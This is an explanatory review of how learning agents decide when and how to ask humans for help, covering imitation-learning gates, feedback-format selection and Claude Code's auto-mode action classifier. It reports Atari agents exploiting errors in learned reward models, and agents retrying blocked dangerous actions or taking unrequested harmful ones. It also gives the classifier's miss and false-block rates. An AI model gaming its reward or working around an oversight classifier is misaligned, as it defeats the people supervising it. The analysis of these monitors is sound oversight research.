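| Method | Driving: expert in control | Driving: success | Four rooms: expert in control | Four rooms: success |
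|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 33% | 100% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger (expert watches) | 45% | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| PVP (expert watches) | 19% | 62% | 12% | 34% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 21% | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| AIM | 24% | 82% | 9% | 63% |
| The expert itself | – | 84% | – | 78% |

In driving, AIM used about as many expert steps as ThriftyDAgger but learned much more from them. In the four rooms, it used about 400 expert steps instead of 2,000. Without the ability to call the human early, its success rate in driving fell from 82% to 57%.

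The expert in all these tests was a trained neural network, which responds instantly and never gets tired. AIM treats any large difference between the agent's action and the expert's as a reason to call. As with blind-spot prediction from demonstrations, a harmless difference could train the gate to call for help the agent doesn't need.

### Fewer takeovers can still mean constant watching

Other methods let the person decide when to take over, but try to make takeovers rarer. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), which Li, Peng and Zhou introduced in 2022, trains a driving agent with a person ready to take the wheel. The agent learns from each takeover and learns to avoid situations that lead to one, so the person drives less over time but still has to watch.

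PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), a later human-gated method, shows how large the difference can be. In the driving test, its expert was in control for 19% of steps, compared with 24% under AIM, but had to watch all 2,000 steps of training. AIM's expert dealt with about 1,900 of 7,700 steps and could ignore the rest. If PVP had also trained for 7,700 steps, its expert would have had to watch all of them.

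### Showing the person a plan

When the robots in these experiments call for help, the person takes over and their own proposed action goes to waste. Often that action would have been right. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, therefore have the robot show its plan when it is unsure. In one test, a robot arm had to put coloured bolts into numbered holes in a model engine. Suppose the instruction is to put the red bolt in hole 3, and the robot marks the bolt and hole it has chosen on a picture of the workspace. The teacher can respond in three ways:

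- If the plan is right, the teacher approves it, and the robot carries it out and saves it as a demonstration.
- If the robot has chosen the yellow bolt, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct response to a different instruction, "put the yellow bolt in hole 3".
- The teacher can demonstrate the right action by clicking on the red bolt and the hole. They do this whenever the plan is wrong, whether or not they relabel it.

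The plan covers a whole movement, so the teacher can see where it will end. This makes approval safer than in Catcher, where the judge considered only one step at a time. It also means the method suits robots with ready-made skills, such as grasping and placing, but not agents that need feedback many times a second.

The gate asks when the robot's uncertainty is above a threshold, and also at random with a fixed probability. Instead of a budget, the user can set the share of wrong plans that the robot should ask about, known as the gate's sensitivity. If the threshold catches a share s of the wrong plans and the robot asks at random with probability p, the total is

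sensitivity = s + p(1 − s)

If the target is 90% and the agent queries at random 20% of the time, s has to be 87.5%. Out of 1,000 wrong plans, the threshold would catch 875 and the random queries would catch 25 of the other 125, for a total of 900.

The robot only learns whether a plan was right if it asks the teacher, so it has to estimate how many mistakes it missed. It bases this estimate on the relation between uncertainty and failure in the plans the teacher has judged. The random queries help by including some plans with low uncertainty. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, the gate reached 89.9% sensitivity for a target of 90%. Without the estimate of missed mistakes, it reached only 63%.

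Luijkx and colleagues trained simulated robots to follow instructions such as packing a named object into a box. After 300 demonstrations of all kinds, their robots did at least as well as those trained with SafeDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, and needed considerably fewer demonstrations from scratch. Their robots also did better with objects that had never appeared in the training instructions, because some of the relabelled mistakes involved those objects.

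How much work this saves depends on what the teacher does between queries. In the engine task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average, relabelling took 7.5 and demonstrating took 7.0. With the robot's planning, movement and reset included, an approved plan took about 37 seconds and a demonstration about 40. A teacher who waits beside the robot therefore saves only about 8% of their time by approving a plan instead of demonstrating. When the researchers assumed that approving took as much effort as demonstrating, their method's advantage during training largely disappeared, although the robots still did better with new objects. When they assumed that relabelling took as much effort too, their method required the most effort of all.

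### Do these gates do better than asking at random?

A gate that asks for help less often than at every step will always save queries, even if its timing is poor. To test the timing, researchers need to compare the gate with an agent that asks equally often but at random. The ThriftyDAgger and AIM experiments did not include this comparison.

The digit test allows an approximate comparison with asking at random. With a sensitivity target of 80% and random queries 5% of the time, the gate queried the human on 80% of the agent's mistakes and 32% of its correct answers. If the agent is wrong about 200 images in 1,000, it would need about 413 queries to catch 160 mistakes, while an agent that asked at random would need 800. The gate roughly halves the number of queries here, but the benefit can disappear at a lower target. When the target was 10% and the agent also asked at random 10% of the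 time, the random queries alone met the target, and the gate did no better than chance.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) introduces a gate called SPARQ and compares it with random querying. SPARQ uses learning progress, rather than the robot's current state, to decide when to query. The robot asks when its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, provided it has queries left in its budget and has waited long enough since the last one. The task was to pick up a cube from a table in a simulator, and a simulated oracle answered the queries.

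| When the robot asks | Success | Share of budget used | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ matched the final success rate of full feedback with half the queries, but asking at random did too, with slightly fewer. The saving therefore came from asking less often, not from choosing when to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The robot only had to track the cube's two coordinates and received extra reward for getting closer, so most queries were about equally useful. The attempts were also very short. A robot that asked at every step needed only 1.33 queries per success, which suggests that it usually reached the cube in one or two steps, leaving almost no choice about when to ask.

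They argue that SPARQ still has an advantage because it learned more steadily and spread its queries more evenly, which could be less tiring for a person. No people took part in the experiment, so the effect on fatigue remains to be tested.

Selective querying should help more when only a few steps are worth asking about. If half of an agent's 10,000 steps are worth asking about, 100 random queries will include about 50 useful ones, and a perfect gate can at most double that. If only 100 of the steps are worth asking about, 100 random queries will include about one useful one, and a perfect gate could find all 100. If a fraction f of steps is worth asking about, a perfect gate is at most 1/f times as efficient as random querying.

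Long tasks with a few delicate moments, such as the ring task, therefore gain more from selective querying than picking up a cube does. Selection matters even more for preventing harm. A random query can teach an agent something useful at almost any time, but to prevent a particular mistake, the agent has to ask just before making it. The gate also has to detect the steps that matter. If an agent is confident about an action that turns out to be wrong, a gate based on uncertainty will miss it, and only a random query might catch it.

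### When the need for help can fade away

With a fixed budget, the number of queries keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. Ideally, an agent would ask less and less often while staying safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that this is possible under certain conditions.

In this model, an agent takes T steps, and at each one it either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps safely. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus its own. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

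Without further assumptions, no agent can achieve this goal. In the worst case, an agent whose query rate falls to zero as T grows has regret approaching 1 and is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into so many groups that the agent never asks about most of them. An answer about one group gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess about the rest. Even if each wrong guess carries only a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over 10,000 wrong guesses is less than one in 20,000.

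Both the query rate and the regret go to zero if the following conditions hold:

- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in x, then |μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| is at most a constant, L, times the distance between x and x′.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a set that the agent knows, and this set is simple enough to learn from examples. For some sets, the situations also have to be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly.
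- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about, and the situations don't spread out too quickly over time.

The agent in the proof queries the mentor at random with a small probability and uses the answers to work out which policy the mentor is following. This limits the number of mistakes. The agent also asks whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not taken in any situation close enough to the current one, which limits the damage from any single mistake. The second rule is a form of the novelty test in ThriftyDAgger.

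The guarantee is slow to take effect. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the query rate shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), and the limit on regret in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table shows how much longer the agent must run to halve the limit on its query rate, ignoring constants and slower-growing terms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Increase in running time needed to halve the query limit |
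|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times |
| 2 | 1,024 times |
| 10 | About 4.4 trillion times |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far less help. But the simulated robot in the ring task had a state of 51 numbers, so the theorem can't guarantee a useful reduction for that task.

The conditions also exclude some of the failures in earlier experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. For example, measuring the distance between situations won't help an agent whose description of the room leaves out the rug. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor may end up just as careless.

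An agent could avoid catastrophe by never getting anything done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward where some mistakes are permanent and nobody can reset the agent. Under similar conditions, both the query rate and the average reward lost per step, compared with the mentor, go to zero. Some earlier guarantees covered only how well an agent acted in whatever state it had reached, so a car that had already crashed could count as a success. The new guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so a crash counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

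## Which kind of feedback should the agent ask for on a limited budget?

A gate determines when the agent calls a person, but the agent must also choose what kind of feedback to request. In *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose which states to ask about and which feedback format to use before each round of questions. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, the 2026 version of the study, revises the method and adds a test with people.

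The robot can ask for approvals, corrections or demo-action mismatch, in which the person demonstrates one safe action in each state the robot asks about. The researchers also added several other formats:

- In annotated approvals and annotated corrections, the person also says whether the damage would be mild or severe.
- In rankings, the person picks the safer of two actions.
- With gaze, the robot records where the person is looking and labels an action acceptable if it goes in the same direction.

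### Choosing which states to ask about

The robot first groups states with similar features into clusters. In a room with vases, it might have one cluster for empty squares, one for vases on carpet and one for vases on a hard floor. It then asks most about the clusters where its predictions were most wrong, which it measures with a learning gap:

gap(s) = Σ p(l) · log [p(l) / q(l)]

The sum covers three labels l (harmless, mild and severe). p(l) is the share of actions in state s that have label l, according to the person's answers so far. q(l) is the same share according to the predictions the robot made before the latest answers. This formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the shares match. The robot uses its old predictions because predictions already updated on the answers would hide its mistakes.

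In the paper's example, the robot predicts that all four actions in a state are harmless, and the person then rejects one. A plain rejection doesn't show how bad the damage is, so the robot labels the action severe. The labels are now 75% harmless and 25% severe, while the robot had predicted 100% harmless. The formula divides 25% by zero, which makes the gap infinite, so a working program has to replace the zeros with small numbers. If it uses 1%, the gap is 0.60.

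The 2026 formula compares only the shares of each label, so it can miss mistakes. If the robot predicts that moving west will break a vase and the person says that only moving east will, the shares are identical and the gap is zero. The 2024 version avoids this problem by comparing the labels action by action.

A cluster's gap is the average gap over the states the robot asked about there in the previous round. The robot divides its next questions among the clusters in proportion to their gaps, but always asks about at least one state in each.

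### Choosing the format

The robot needs two facts about the person for each format, f. One is the probability of getting an answer, ψ(f), and the other is the cost of answering in time or mental effort, C(f). It chooses the format with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / [V(f) · C(f)] + √[log t / (n(f) + ε)]

Here t is the current round number, n(f) is how many times the person has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square-root term is an exploration bonus that makes the robot more likely to try formats it has rarely used.

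V(f) is best read as the error that remains after the robot has learned from a format, so a lower value is better. In the 2024 version, V(f) is the divergence between the person's labels and the robot's predictions after it has trained on them, and Anand and Saisubramanian define information gain as the inverse of that divergence. The 2026 paper calls V(f) itself the information gain and says that the robot maximises it, but the rule divides by V(f), so a larger value lowers the score.

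A low remaining error doesn't always mean the answers were useful. If the person only confirms what the robot already predicted, V(f) will be close to zero and the format will get a very high score. The algorithm also starts every V(f) at zero, so the robot can't apply the rule as printed until it has tried each format.

The balance between the two parts of the score depends on the unit of cost. Measuring C(f) in minutes instead of seconds makes the first part 60 times as large and leaves the exploration bonus unchanged. The bonus also counts answers, not requests, so if a person never answers in some format, the robot will keep requesting that format.

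### Two rounds with numbers

Suppose a robot in the room with vases has tried approvals, corrections and demo-action mismatch once each, and asks about ten states per round. The answer probabilities and costs below come from the 2024 experiments, but the learning gaps and remaining errors are invented.

In round 4, the gaps are 0.05 for empty squares, 0.15 for vases on carpet and 0.30 for vases on a hard floor. The robot therefore asks about one state from the first cluster, three from the second and six from the third. The exploration bonus is √(log 4), or 1.18, for every format.

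| Format | ψ | C | V before round 4 | Score in round 4 | V before round 5 | Score in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 | 0.20 | 1.46 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Corrections | 0.70 | 8 | 0.10 | **2.05** | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| Demo-action mismatch | 0.60 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.48 | 0.40 | **1.57** |

The robot asks for corrections and learns from them that vases on carpet also break, which it had not expected. Its model doesn't yet fit the new labels well, so the remaining error for corrections rises to 0.20. The gaps are now 0.02, 0.40 and 0.08, so in round 5 the robot asks about one empty square, eight vases on carpet and one on a hard floor.

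The robot also switches to demo-action mismatch, because corrections have a smaller exploration bonus after a second use and a larger remaining error. If the error had stayed at 0.10, corrections would have scored 1.77 and the robot would have asked for them again. Corrections scored lower partly because they revealed something new, which is a strange reason to stop asking for them.

### Results in simulation

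Across the versions of the study, the researchers used four simulated tasks:

- In navigation, a robot crosses a city. Driving over grass does mild damage, and driving over grass with puddles does severe damage. Some damage is unavoidable.
- In the vase task, breaking a vase on carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.
- In the pushing task, an unwrapped box damages some areas. The robot can avoid all damage by wrapping the box first, which costs as much as one move.
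- In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and being hit counts as severe.

The researchers compared adaptive selection with always using the format that used the least budget, always using the one most likely to get an answer, and choosing the format adaptively but the states at random. They also compared it with an earlier method, here called reliability-based selection, that considers how rationally the person answers. Adaptive selection did at least as well as these methods. The table shows the average number of mild and severe side effects in the 2024 version, with a budget of 400.

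| Task | Knows every penalty | Asks nothing | Reliability-based | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, avoidable damage | 0.09 mild, 0.03 severe | 3.68 mild, 4.22 severe | 1.44 mild, 0.90 severe | 0.11 mild, 0.05 severe |
| Vase, unavoidable damage | 1.97 mild, 1.09 severe | 6.78 mild, 4.83 severe | 0.82 mild, 5.14 severe | 0.66 mild, 1.33 severe |
| Box-pushing | None | 14.40 mild, 5.11 severe | 18.61 mild, 0.51 severe | None |
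| Freeway | 3.60 severe | 751.80 severe | 8.20 severe | 6.00 severe |

Avoiding damage made the robots slower. In navigation, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* reports an average task cost of 64.8 for adaptive selection, which is 80% higher than the 36.1 for a robot that asked nothing and ignored the damage, and 26% higher than the 51.4 for one that knew every penalty. The paper nevertheless describes the effect on task performance as not substantial. Unlike the earlier box-pushing method, this one adds the task cost and the penalties with equal weight, so it has no slack to limit the loss in task performance.

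These tasks were also very easy to learn. In the vase task, the model used only two features, whether there was a vase and whether the floor had carpet. That gives three kinds of state with four moves in each, or at most 12 cases. At the 2024 rates of 5 to 9 per round, a budget of 400 allows 44 to 80 rounds, each covering several states.

### Single formats and pairs

Anand and Saisubramanian also measured how accurately the robot predicted side effects when it learned from one format alone.

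| Feedback | Vase, avoidable | Vase, unavoidable | Box-pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated corrections | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Adaptive selection | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Corrections | 83% | 77% | 70% |
| Approval | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| Annotated approval | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| Demo-action mismatch | 71% | 65% | 62% |

Annotated corrections were more accurate than adaptive selection in every case, so the robot gains no accuracy by switching formats if someone is willing to watch it and describe each problem. Adaptive selection is useful when the person can't or won't keep watching. Plain corrections also prevented side effects with few samples, but they rely on constant guidance, which the researchers consider a limitation. Demo-action mismatch needs less guidance but prevented less damage, and approvals needed many more samples.

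Accuracy can be a poor guide to behaviour. In box-pushing, the adaptive robot never correctly identified a severe side effect, but it caused no damage, probably because wrapping the box prevents both mild and severe damage. In Freeway, where about 300,000 of the 304,000 states are harmless, a model trained on gaze was 98.68% accurate but identified no severe side effects.

Combining two feedback formats usually helped. Approvals and rankings both worked considerably better when the robot also received corrections; rankings alone were not very effective. Combining approvals with annotated approvals still required many samples.

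The order of feedback types also mattered. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* found that starting with demonstrations and then using corrections led to less damage in the box-pushing task on a small budget. Starting with corrections was better in the vase task with unavoidable damage. The 2024 version also tested a vase task with avoidable damage, where starting with demonstrations again worked better. This suggests that the best order depends on whether the robot can avoid the damage, since a demonstrator with no harmless option can't show the robot a safe action.

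With six formats, there are 30 ways to pick one to use first and another second, and a designer can't easily predict which will work best. When the researchers gave every format the same cost and chance of an answer, the robot used annotated corrections mainly in early rounds and approvals later. Corrections cover only the actions the robot currently plans to take, while approvals can cover any action.

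The costs usually assumed in these experiments may not match what people experience. The 2024 version gave approval the highest cost, 9, and demo-action mismatch the lowest, 5. But the people who taught the robot arm rated approval as less work, at 2.11 compared with 2.62 for demo-action mismatch. If these workload ratings replaced the assumed costs in the scoring rule, the ratio of ψ to C for demo-action mismatch would fall from more than twice that for approval to slightly below it.

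### When people give the answers

The simulated people in these experiments answered immediately and accurately whenever they answered. Their chance of answering never changed, whereas a real person who leaves for an hour will miss every request in that hour. In the 2026 algorithm, each unanswered request still uses some of the budget.

In the robot arm test, each of the 30 participants first practised on four questions in every format and rated how likely they were to answer and how much effort answering took. The robot's values for ψ and C came from these ratings. The participants then trained the arm in four ways.

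| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Adaptive states, demo-action mismatch only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Reliability-based selection | 5.00 | 2.64 |

Choosing the states at random tripled the penalty, so deciding where to ask mattered at least as much as deciding how to ask. Adaptive selection's advantage over reliability-based selection was only about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. Adaptive selection also didn't significantly reduce the workload, since the only significant difference there was between random states and reliability-based selection. The participants used four formats and didn't test fixed pairs, so the findings about order are still based on simulated answers.

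### Demonstrations first, then corrections

Earlier researchers fixed the order of feedback in advance. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. A person flew the drone for the first half of the training flights, then watched it fly itself and took over with a joystick when necessary. Four people took part, and the researchers compared this sequence with demonstrations alone and corrections alone for the same number of flights.

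After 20 flights, the drone landed successfully 90% of the time with demonstrations and corrections combined, and 76% with demonstrations alone. After eight flights, the figures were 75% and 54%, but after four there was little difference. Corrections alone did worst, because the drone started with random behaviour and had no example of a good landing. With the combined method, it learned reasonable starting behaviour from the demonstrations, then learned from the corrections how to recover from its own mistakes.

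The combined method also used 38% fewer human actions over the 20 flights, about 1,570 instead of 2,530. At 10.5 actions per second, that cut the time the person spent flying from about four minutes to two and a half, but the person still had to watch every flight. Goecks and colleagues suggest that the drone could eventually stop and request help when its confidence is low. They don't determine the best time to switch from demonstrations to corrections.

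### Do demonstrations reduce the number of later questions?

A demonstration can save questions by ruling out many possible goals at once. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested this on robots that learn by asking which of two movements a person prefers. The robot describes the person's goal as a set of weights on features, such as the arm's height and its distance from an obstacle. At first, all weights are equally likely. After a demonstration, the probability of each set of weights is proportional to

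exp(β × score of the demonstration under those weights)

where β expresses how well the robot expects the person to demonstrate. If β is 1 and one set of weights scores the demonstration two points higher than another, it becomes e², or about seven, times as likely. The robot can then concentrate its questions on the weights that remain plausible.

In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten questions matched the accuracy of many more questions without a demonstration.

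| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

On the arm, three demonstrations worked less well than one, though better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations on the arm. In the example above, if three demonstrations all favoured the same wrong weights, those weights would appear e⁶ (about 400) times as likely as the right ones, and the robot would need more answers to correct its estimate.

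At five seconds per answer, asking ten fewer questions on the arm saves 50 seconds, and the demonstration that replaces them could easily take longer. But the real robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, so asking ten fewer would also save seven and a half minutes of waiting. Fifteen people trained the robot with one demonstration and 15 questions and, separately, with five demonstrations and no questions. They preferred the combination and thought the resulting robot did the task better, but they didn't rate it as easier to train.

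A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), still starts with demonstrations but also considers how well the person can answer each question. Both methods need the robot to know which features matter. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. When the robot using Palan and colleagues' method lacked one of three relevant features, a more flexible method that learned its own reward function was more suitable.

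The savings can be much larger on long tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games. Each agent first imitated an expert's recordings, then learned a reward model from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The largest budget was 6,800 comparisons, or more than nine hours at five seconds each. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

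Results for individual games varied widely around this average. In Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, because they rarely reached any situation worth comparing. Demonstrations made no significant difference in several other games, and they hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly.

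The researchers also generated comparisons from demonstrations, without asking anyone, by assuming that every expert clip was better than the agent's early clips. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had missed a good strategy. Most of the other comparisons came from a simulated oracle. When contractors supplied those comparisons instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

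Demonstrations did not remove the need for a person during training. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents with reward models from successful runs, without updating them further. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit errors in the models, so their predicted reward rose while their real scores collapsed. The exploitation did not persist when the annotator kept making comparisons throughout training, because they could mark the bad behaviour as soon as it became common.

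## Can a model approve the actions of a language-model agent?

A language-model agent uses software tools to follow written instructions, for instance to book a flight or repair a program. Many of its steps need the user's permission, so a single task can produce dozens of requests. A model can answer these requests for the user in two ways. It can learn from the user's past decisions to predict the next one, or it can judge each action against written rules and the user's instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI use rule-based judgement in their programming agents, while predicting individual users' decisions is still at the research stage.

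### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested prediction on requests for personal data. They asked 205 people in the US to imagine that they were training a personal assistant. Each person saw 20 tasks and decided whether the assistant could share items of data, such as a passport number for a flight booking. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. In a quarter of the tasks, the researchers included data that the task didn't need.

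The system combines the user's history with the choices of similar users. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions and a short description of them, including their age group, education and attitude to privacy. It predicts how the user would answer a new request and gives a confidence score. Because the examples are part of the model's instructions, it doesn't need retraining when the user makes another decision or an unfamiliar kind of data comes up.

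The system uses collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems, to draw on the choices of similar users. The filter assigns a list of numbers to every user and every request, and adjusts the lists so that people who made similar decisions have similar lists. To score a request for a user, it multiplies their lists number by number and adds the results. For a user with the list (0.8, 0.2), a request for calendar access with the list (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.82, and a request for a tax number with the list (0.1, −0.6) scores −0.04, so the user is more likely to allow the first. The system adds the filter's most reliable predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to the language model's instructions as extra examples. Adding the less reliable ones made the results worse.

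The researchers tested the system on tasks it had not seen.

| Past tasks in the user's history | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

A few past decisions helped a lot. The choices of similar users added little once the system had the user's full history, since the language model reached 84.4% without them.

Wu and colleagues scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of those 7,563 answers were "always". As a baseline, a program that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the system with no history. But it would also have shared everything that users wanted to withhold, whereas the system correctly refused about 69% of those requests.

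### How many questions does prediction save?

An assistant that is wrong 15% of the time may be unacceptable for handling personal data. The researchers therefore tried letting the system decide only when its confidence was at least 0.91, which raised its accuracy to 94.4%. But only 25.9% of requests met that threshold. For 100 requests, the two options compare as follows.

| When the system decides | Requests that reach the user | Requests decided wrongly |
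|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | About 15 |
| Only when its confidence is high | About 74 | About 1.5 |

Of the 15 wrong decisions, about five would share data the user wanted to withhold, and ten would withhold data the user was willing to share. The strict threshold avoids most of these errors, but the user still has to answer three-quarters of the questions.

The saving could be smaller in practice. On average, participants answered "always" to 33.8% of requests and "never" to 10.7%, so more than half of their answers applied to one occasion only. The accuracy figures exclude these one-time answers, and people who give them may well want to be asked again.

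Some decisions were also much harder to predict than others. For payment details, accuracy was 59.1%, and the system refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. The system correctly predicted only 49% of the answers from one participant, who shared data freely for travel and health but often refused for shopping and finance.

A more accurate model would still copy people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task required some item of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would share it just as often.

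### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. A separate Claude model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run and decides whether the user has authorised them. Anthropic describes the classifier as a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, and doesn't mention training it on users' approvals. The Atari Blocker, by contrast, learned from a person's vetoes. Anthropic did use human refusals in testing, building one test set partly from actions that its employees had denied.

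The classifier reviews only some actions. Claude Code can read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check, because users can review and undo those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including network requests and shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. Users can also write rules that allow or forbid particular actions.

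The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it also receives the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions.

If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, a classifier that isn't shown the agent's messages or the tool results can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. But when Anthropic included this information, the classifier did worse on a test of unauthorised actions. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

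By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the project, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and changing systems that customers are using. A vague request doesn't count as permission for a drastic action. If the user says "clean up old branches", for example, the classifier blocks the agent from deleting branches (separate versions of the code) on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

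The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that the agent would overwrite. This normally covers one action. The user can also forbid an action in conversation, and the classifier will then block it even if the default rules allow it. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the classifier can lose the restriction if this removes the message that stated it, so only a written rule is guaranteed to last.

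When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. If the agent is unattended, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

Auto mode was optional at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that it became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Later versions of Claude Code made it the default on every plan.

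### Missed dangers and false blocks

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter first decides whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the classifier then reasons through the decision using the same information.

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised. The quick filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, assuming that ten are dangerous.

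| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage prevents about 800 false blocks but lets through one additional dangerous action. Even with both stages, about five out of six blocks would be mistakes, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones.

The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). Anthropic also used this test set to adjust the first stage, so the classifier might do worse on new cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite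 the project's history.

Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it more chances to do harm. If it tried a dangerous action in three ways, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through. The real risk should be lower, because Claude Code instructs the agent to find a safer approach rather than work around the block.

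After a false block, the agent usually tries again without interrupting the user. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 15% of sessions with 40 actions would have at least one false block. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, a figure that doesn't separate false blocks from correct ones. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

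Each check also takes time and computing power, because it sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to the classifier, and the agent has to wait for a reply. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the checks might slightly increase cost and delay. In August, Anthropic stopped charging users on individual and Team plans for the checks. On Enterprise plans and accounts that pay by usage, separate classifier calls still count towards usage, but there is no separate call when Anthropic's servers make the check as part of the agent's main request.

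### Harm in real sessions and staged attacks

Error rates on individual actions don't show how much harm users experience. Anthropic therefore examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting records from a live database. Harm at this level that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

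This doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two groups at random, and people who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. The model that graded the sessions could have made mistakes, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Comparing the overall risk would require the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode.

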